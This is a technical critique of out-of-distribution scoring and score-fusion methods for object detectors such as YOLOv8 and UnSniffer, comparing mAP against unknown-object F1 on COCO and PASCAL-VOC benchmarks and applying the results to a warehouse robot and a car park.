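PLUM and SAFE are easier to use on a robot that must react immediately, and PLUM is the better choice based on the two checks. A wildlife survey can process its photographs overnight, so RUNA or SAM3-O2D2 may be practical. The survey could also run SAM3 only on the boxes that PLUM flags as suspicious. Because SAM3 runs once per predicted class, this would save time only in images where at least one predicted class has no suspicious boxes.

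## Balancing known against unknown objects and combining scores

Combining two scores from the same frozen detector takes far less computation than running a second model such as SAM3, but it is worthwhile only if the extra unknown objects it finds justify the known objects it rejects. The choice of confidence threshold, distance and clustering involves the same trade-off. Martinez-Seras and colleagues measured this trade-off for YOLOv8 with FMap, with three logit-based scores (MSP, energy and ODIN), and with pairs of these methods.

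### The trade-off curve

Martinez-Seras and colleagues plot every combination of distance, clustering method and confidence threshold as a point. The horizontal axis is mAP on COCO-Mix, and the vertical axis is the sum of U-F1 on COCO-OoD and U-F1 on COCO-Mix. The non-dominated points form the trade-off curve. A point is non-dominated if no other tested combination is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

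These are five of the points:

| Configuration | Confidence threshold | mAP, COCO-Mix | Summed U-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMap, L1, one cluster | 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.320 |
| FMap, L2, ten clusters | 0.01 | 0.341 | 0.504 |
| FMap with SDR, cosine, ten clusters | 0.01 | 0.323 | 0.582 |
| MSP | 0.05 | 0.446 | 0.576 |
| MSP | 0.001 | 0.448 | 0.425 |

Of the two FMap configurations without SDR, one has the higher mAP and the other has the higher U-F1, so neither dominates the other. MSP at a threshold of 0.05 dominates both.

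A non-dominated configuration can still be a poor choice. Among MSP settings alone, MSP at 0.001 is non-dominated because its mAP is 0.002 higher than at 0.05, but few users would accept a summed U-F1 that is 0.151 lower in exchange for that gain.

The sum on the vertical axis also hides some differences, because U-F1 is about twice as high on COCO-OoD as on COCO-Mix and the sum therefore mostly reflects images that contain no known objects. Neither axis shows A-OSE, the number of unknown objects labeled as known, but Martinez-Seras and colleagues print it next to the non-dominated points.

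### Lowering the confidence threshold with MSP

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 has a large effect on how many unknown objects MSP finds and almost none on known objects:

| Measure | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| U-REC, COCO-OoD | 0.298 | 0.483 |
| U-PRE, COCO-OoD | 0.565 | 0.206 |
| U-F1, COCO-OoD | 0.390 | 0.289 |
| U-REC, COCO-Mix | 0.153 | 0.329 |
| U-PRE, COCO-Mix | 0.237 | 0.086 |
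| A-OSE, COCO-Mix | 123 | 135 |
| mAP, PASCAL-VOC | 0.719 | 0.724 |

On COCO-OoD, the lower threshold finds about 306 more of the 1,655 unknown objects. It also adds about 2,700 false "unknown" boxes, or nearly nine for each extra object found. The average number of false "unknown" boxes per image rises from less than one to about six.

On COCO-Mix, MSP finds about 467 more unknown objects while A-OSE rises by only 12, so MSP flags nearly all the additional boxes that land on unknown objects. But it also flags about 8,000 more boxes on known objects and background, so this probably doesn't show that it can distinguish unknown objects precisely. At such a low threshold, the system behaves much like a rule that labels every low-confidence box unknown.

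That would also explain why mAP hardly changes. Low-confidence boxes on known objects could raise mAP slightly, but only if they kept their known labels.

Montoya and colleagues write that the confidence threshold is usually the one that gives the highest mAP on known objects. For MSP, mAP is a poor guide to this choice because it differs by only 0.005 between two settings, one of which produces several times as many false alarms as the other.

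### FMap against MSP

A fair comparison of FMap and MSP looks at their mAP on known objects when their U-F1 on unknown objects is about the same. With SDR, cosine distance and ten clusters, FMap reaches a U-F1 of 0.392 on COCO-OoD and an mAP of 0.471 on PASCAL-VOC. MSP, the logit-based score, reaches a similar U-F1 of 0.390 with a much higher mAP of 0.719.

Those two results use different confidence thresholds, 0.01 for FMap and 0.05 for MSP. With both at 0.05, the detector supplies the same boxes to each:

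| Measure | MSP | FMap with SDR, cosine, ten clusters |
|---|---|---|
| U-PRE, COCO-OoD | 0.565 | 0.581 |
| U-REC, COCO-OoD | 0.298 | 0.287 |
| U-F1, COCO-Mix | 0.186 | 0.180 |
| A-OSE, COCO-Mix | 123 | 166 |
| mAP, PASCAL-VOC | 0.719 | 0.507 |
| mAP, COCO-Mix | 0.446 | 0.357 |

Precision and recall for unknown objects are nearly equal, but FMap has a much lower mAP.

MSP at 0.05 dominates 30 of the 33 FMap configurations that Martinez-Seras and colleagues list in their appendix, which include some with SDR and some with EUL, the procedure that proposes extra boxes. The other three all use SDR with cosine distance at a threshold of 0.01. Their summed U-F1 is at most 0.006 higher than MSP's, and their mAP on COCO-Mix is at least 0.117 lower.

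Part of FMap's disadvantage may come from its OoD thresholds, which seem to reject far more than the intended 5% of known objects. FMap has a threshold for each class and stride, while the logit-based scores appear to have only one for each class, so each of FMap's thresholds is set from fewer examples. Better thresholds would probably raise FMap's mAP and lower its U-REC. One could test whether the features themselves are worse by setting FMap and the logit-based scores to reject the same share of known boxes in new images, then comparing how many unknown objects each flags.

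### Three ways to combine two scores

Suppose the detector labels a giraffe "horse", MSP accepts the box, and FMap flags it. A combined system needs a rule for such disagreements. Martinez-Seras and colleagues tested three:

- OR declares a box unknown if at least one score flags it.
- AND declares a box unknown only if both scores flag it.
- SCORE adds up how far each score lies from its threshold, so a strong verdict can outweigh a weak one.

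The giraffe is unknown under OR and stays a horse under AND. Under SCORE, the result depends on the distances from the two thresholds.

OR and AND change the false-alarm rate even if the individual thresholds stay the same. If each score wrongly flags 5% of known boxes and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\mathrm{OR}}=1-0.95^2=9.75\%,\qquad r_{\mathrm{AND}}=0.05^2=0.25\%$$

where $r$ is the share of known boxes that the combined system rejects. If the two scores instead flag exactly the same boxes, both rules reject 5%, and combining them changes nothing. In every case,

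$$r_{\mathrm{OR}}+r_{\mathrm{AND}}=r_A+r_B$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rates of the individual scores. The same equation holds for the share of unknown boxes that the system flags. For example, if two independent scores flag 60% and 50% of unknown boxes, OR flags 80% and AND flags 30%.

OR will therefore usually find more unknown objects than either score alone, but so will a single score with a stricter threshold. A fair test would compare the rules at the same rate of rejected known boxes. If the scores are independent, keeping that rate at 5% would require each score to reject about 2.5% of known boxes under OR, and about 22% under AND. Martinez-Seras and colleagues don't describe this adjustment, so their results mix the effect of combining two scores with the effect of rejecting more or fewer boxes.

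SCORE first converts each score to a value between −1 and 1. Let $S$ be a score that is higher for more familiar objects, $\tau$ its threshold, and $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ the lowest and highest values among known objects. With linear pieces, the conversion is

$$f=\begin{cases}\min\!\left(1,\ \dfrac{S-\tau}{S_{\max}-\tau}\right)&\text{if }S\ge\tau\\[2ex]\max\!\left(-1,\ -\dfrac{\tau-S}{\tau-S_{\min}}\right)&\text{if }S<\tau\end{cases}$$

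The system declares a box unknown if the sum of the two converted values is 0 or less. Suppose the giraffe has an MSP of 0.7, the threshold is 0.6, and the highest MSP of a known object is 1. Its converted MSP is 0.25. For FMap, suppose the giraffe's distance is 13, the threshold is 10, and the largest distance of a known object is 14. Its converted distance is −0.75. The sum is −0.5, so the system declares the giraffe unknown.

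A single extreme example can distort the conversion. If one odd horse in the training images had a distance of 30, the giraffe's converted FMap value would be only −0.15. The sum would rise to 0.10, and the giraffe would pass as a horse. Ranking each score among known boxes, as PLUM does with its distance, would avoid this, because one odd horse changes a rank by at most one place.

### Testing the case for mixed pairs

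Martinez-Seras and colleagues conclude that combining a feature-based score with a logit-based one works better than other combinations. Their argument is that the two kinds of score make different mistakes, while two logit-based scores largely repeat each other. These results bear on the claim:

| System | Confidence threshold | mAP, PASCAL-VOC | U-F1, COCO-OoD | U-F1, COCO-Mix | A-OSE, COCO-Mix |
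|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.05 | 0.719 | 0.390 | 0.186 | 123 |
| MSP OR FMap | 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.397 | 0.193 | 79 |
| MSP OR ODIN | 0.05 | 0.702 | 0.399 | 0.188 | 106 |
| MSP OR ODIN | 0.01 | 0.702 | 0.393 | 0.184 | 107 |
| MSP SCORE ODIN | 0.01 | 0.727 | 0.376 | 0.181 | 144 |
| MSP AND ODIN | 0.01 | 0.734 | 0.375 | 0.179 | 159 |
| MSP AND FMap with SDR | 0.01 | 0.765 | 0.362 | 0.188 | 262 |

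Both versions of FMap here use cosine distance and HDBSCAN clustering.

The A-OSE values support the argument that the scores make different mistakes. An unknown object keeps its known label under OR only if both scores accept it, and under AND if either score does. The difference in A-OSE between the two rules is therefore the number of unknown objects on which the scores disagree. For MSP and ODIN at a threshold of 0.01, that is 159 − 107, or 52.

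The published results don't include OR and AND for MSP and FMap with identical settings, but the overlap can be estimated. FMap with SDR alone has an A-OSE of 211 at this threshold. MSP's should be about 130, because it is 123 at 0.05 and 135 at 0.001. Since 262 objects pass at least one of the two scores, about 130 + 211 − 262 = 79 pass both. About 183 pass only one, more than three times as many as for MSP and ODIN. The errors still aren't independent, because if they were, only about 37 objects would pass both.

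However, disagreement with MSP isn't always useful, since a filter that flagged boxes at random would also disagree with it often. Disagreement helps only if the combined system performs better, which depends on the combination rule.

With OR, adding FMap is little better than adding ODIN. At a threshold of 0.05, the two systems have nearly the same U-F1 on both test sets. Their sums are 0.590 and 0.587, so a mixed pair has the highest summed U-F1 by only 0.003. The pair with FMap mislabels 27 fewer unknown objects, 1% of those in COCO-Mix, but its mAP on PASCAL-VOC is 0.567, compared with 0.702 for the pair with ODIN. For most uses, MSP with ODIN is the better OR system.

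With AND, the mixed pair has an advantage. At 0.01, replacing ODIN with FMap raises mAP from 0.734 to 0.765 on PASCAL-VOC and from 0.456 to 0.493 on COCO-Mix, while the summed U-F1 stays almost the same (0.554 and 0.550). Combining scores with different errors should help here, because the system rejects a known object only when both scores flag it as unknown. However, 103 more unknown objects keep a known label.

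The claim is therefore too broad. Mixing the two kinds of score helps users who want to protect known objects and can tolerate more wrong labels, but it hasn't been shown to help those who want to find more unknown objects.

Neither result rules out the simpler alternative of using MSP alone with a different OoD threshold. A looser threshold would also reject fewer known objects and let more unknown ones through. Without a comparison to this alternative, even the advantage of the mixed AND system might come from flagging fewer boxes.

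### Why fusion appears to beat the plain detector

MSP AND FMap has an mAP of 0.765, higher than the 0.750 that Martinez-Seras and colleagues list for YOLOv8 without any OoD score. Two other AND systems reach 0.775 and 0.788. These higher mAPs probably aren't mainly due to the removal of boxes, although removing boxes can raise mAP if most of the removed boxes are wrong.

Among the systems at a confidence threshold of 0.01, mAP is higher when the rule flags fewer boxes. It rises from 0.702 with OR to 0.727 with SCORE and 0.734 with AND for MSP and ODIN. If flagging boxes lowers mAP, the plain detector should have a higher mAP than all of these systems at the same threshold.

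The 0.750 more likely comes from a higher confidence threshold. Martinez-Seras and colleagues give no threshold for that result, while the AND systems use thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01. A higher threshold cuts off the end of the precision-recall curve. For example, if the boxes above the threshold cover only 75% of the horses, the average precision for horses can't exceed 0.75, even if every box is correct. Lower thresholds add boxes on some of the remaining horses.

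If this is right, every method lowers mAP by more than the listed baseline suggests. At a threshold of 0.001, MSP has an mAP of 0.724, and an AND system with FMap has 0.786. If the plain detector scores at least 0.786 there, MSP keeps at most 92% of the detector's mAP, instead of the 97% calculated from the listed baseline. MSP's lead over FMap doesn't change, because both are compared with the same baseline.

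Running the plain detector once at each confidence threshold would answer the question. This should take little work, because the README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms links to the trained model and describes scripts for repeating the experiments.

### Choosing settings on the test images

Martinez-Seras and colleagues choose the best configurations by their results on COCO-OoD and COCO-Mix, then report results on the same images. Among many configurations, some will do slightly better than the rest by luck, and this procedure selects them.

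FMap benefits more from this than MSP does. With three distances, four clustering methods and three versions (basic, SDR and EUL), FMap has 36 possible combinations for each confidence threshold, while MSP has one. MSP's lead over FMap is therefore convincing despite the flawed procedure. Small differences between combined systems are unconvincing, such as the one on COCO-OoD between MSP OR FMap, with a U-REC of 0.307, and MSP OR ODIN, with 0.308, which amounts to about two objects.

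It would be better to select each configuration on one half of the images and report its results on the other. Both halves would still contain similar kinds of unknown object, so a stricter test would use images from different sources, for example by choosing the settings on the OpenImages sets from Montoya and colleagues and reporting the results on COCO-Mix. The mAP on PASCAL-VOC test images would still measure the effect on known objects.

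### Comparison with retrained detectors

The next table compares MSP on two frozen detectors with four retrained ones. VOS uses the OoD threshold calculated on COCO-OoD, which gives it an advantage.

| System | mAP, PASCAL-VOC | U-F1, COCO-OoD | U-F1, COCO-Mix | U-REC, COCO-Mix | A-OSE, COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, frozen YOLOv8 | 0.719 | 0.390 | 0.186 | 0.153 | 123 |
| MSP, frozen Faster R-CNN | 0.470 | 0.314 | 0.169 | 0.153 | 588 |
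| VOS | 0.469 | 0.317 | 0.172 | 0.163 | 409 |
| ORE | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.175 | 0.592 | 485 |
| RandBox | 0.790 | 0.329 | 0.156 | 0.259 | 998 |
| UnSniffer | 0.464 | 0.479 | 0.287 | 0.409 | 398 |

UnSniffer has the highest U-F1 on both sets. Its mAP is much lower than that of MSP on YOLOv8, 0.464 against 0.719, but its base detector also has a lower mAP. The listed values are 0.483 for plain Faster R-CNN, on which UnSniffer is based, and 0.750 for YOLOv8. UnSniffer and MSP therefore each keep about 96% of their base detector's mAP, though MSP keeps somewhat less if the listed YOLOv8 value is too low.

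The rows based on Faster R-CNN show more directly that retraining can bring a large improvement, depending on the method. Compared with MSP on the frozen detector, UnSniffer raises U-F1 on COCO-OoD from 0.314 to 0.479 and lowers mAP by only 0.006. VOS has almost the same mAP and U-F1 as MSP but mislabels fewer unknown objects.

UnSniffer also gains recall with less loss of precision than a low confidence threshold does. On COCO-OoD, it has a U-REC of 0.535 and a U-PRE of 0.433. MSP on YOLOv8 at a threshold of 0.001 has a slightly lower U-REC, 0.483, and less than half the U-PRE, 0.206.

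Martinez-Seras and colleagues plot mAP against summed U-F1 for UnSniffer, RandBox and their own systems. The mAP values may not be comparable, because those for Faster R-CNN probably use the stricter COCO-style AP. If all systems used the same measure, UnSniffer's mAP would rise relative to that of the YOLOv8 systems, and it might beat several of them on both scores. In the current plot, those systems appear to offer a different balance between the two.

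RandBox has the highest mAP in the table, but it also has the highest A-OSE. Its 998 wrong labels amount to more than a third of the unknown objects in COCO-Mix. (The true share may be a little lower, because A-OSE probably counts an object more than once if it has several boxes with known labels.)

The low A-OSE that Martinez-Seras and colleagues report for their systems on YOLOv8 probably comes from the detector itself, which outputs no box for most unknown objects. They attribute it to the absence of retraining, but the comparison on Faster R-CNN contradicts this. There, MSP on the frozen detector has an A-OSE of 588, higher than VOS, ORE or UnSniffer.

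### A choice for two users

Consider a warehouse robot that has to stop for unfamiliar obstacles. It must still recognise known objects, so its operator considers only YOLOv8 systems with an mAP of at least 0.70 on PASCAL-VOC. The table gives estimates for COCO-Mix and adds UnSniffer for comparison:

| System | Unknown objects found | Not found or mislabelled | False "unknown" boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
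| MSP, threshold 0.05 | 407 | 2,251 | 1.5 |
| MSP OR ODIN, threshold 0.01 | 593 | 2,065 | 3.5 |
| MSP, threshold 0.001 | 874 | 1,784 | 10.4 |
| UnSniffer | 1,087 | 1,571 | 4.2 |

The best choice depends on how many false alarms the operator would accept to find one more unknown object. Moving from MSP at 0.05 to MSP OR ODIN adds about 10 false boxes for each extra unknown object found, and moving from MSP OR ODIN to MSP at 0.001 adds about 22. MSP OR ODIN is therefore the better choice for an operator who considers a missed obstacle 15 times as bad as a needless stop. If a miss is 30 times as bad, MSP at 0.001 is better, although its ten false alarms per image may prevent a robot from moving much.

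If the operator can replace the detector, UnSniffer is the better choice. It finds more unknown objects than any of the three frozen systems, and compared with MSP at 0.05, it adds fewer than four false boxes for each extra unknown object it finds. The operator would first have to check that UnSniffer recognises known objects well enough, using the same mAP measure for both detectors.

Now consider a car park that counts cars, buses and motorbikes. Every vehicle that the system flags as unknown is missing from the count, while unfamiliar objects are rare. The operator wants to reject as few known objects as possible, which favours AND:

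| System | Confidence threshold | mAP, PASCAL-VOC | Unknown objects found, COCO-Mix | A-OSE, COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP AND ODIN | 0.01 | 0.734 | 548 | 159 |
| MSP AND FMap (SDR, cosine, HDBSCAN) | 0.01 | 0.765 | 476 | 262 |
| MSP AND FMap (SDR, L1, one cluster) | 0.005 | 0.788 | 340 | 591 |

Of these, MSP AND FMap with cosine distance is a reasonable compromise. Switching to L1 distance and the lower confidence threshold would add 0.023 to mAP but more than double the number of unknown objects given a known label. Those errors matter here too, because a forklift labelled "car" inflates the count.

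Before building the combined system, the operator should try MSP alone, with an OoD threshold that accepts 99% of known vehicles instead of 95%. This needs no cluster centres or trained projection. The test should use new images from the car park's own cameras and count the known vehicles it rejects, since mAP gives little weight to low-confidence boxes that still matter for a count. FMap is worth adding only if the combined system flags more unknown objects than MSP alone for the same number of rejected vehicles.
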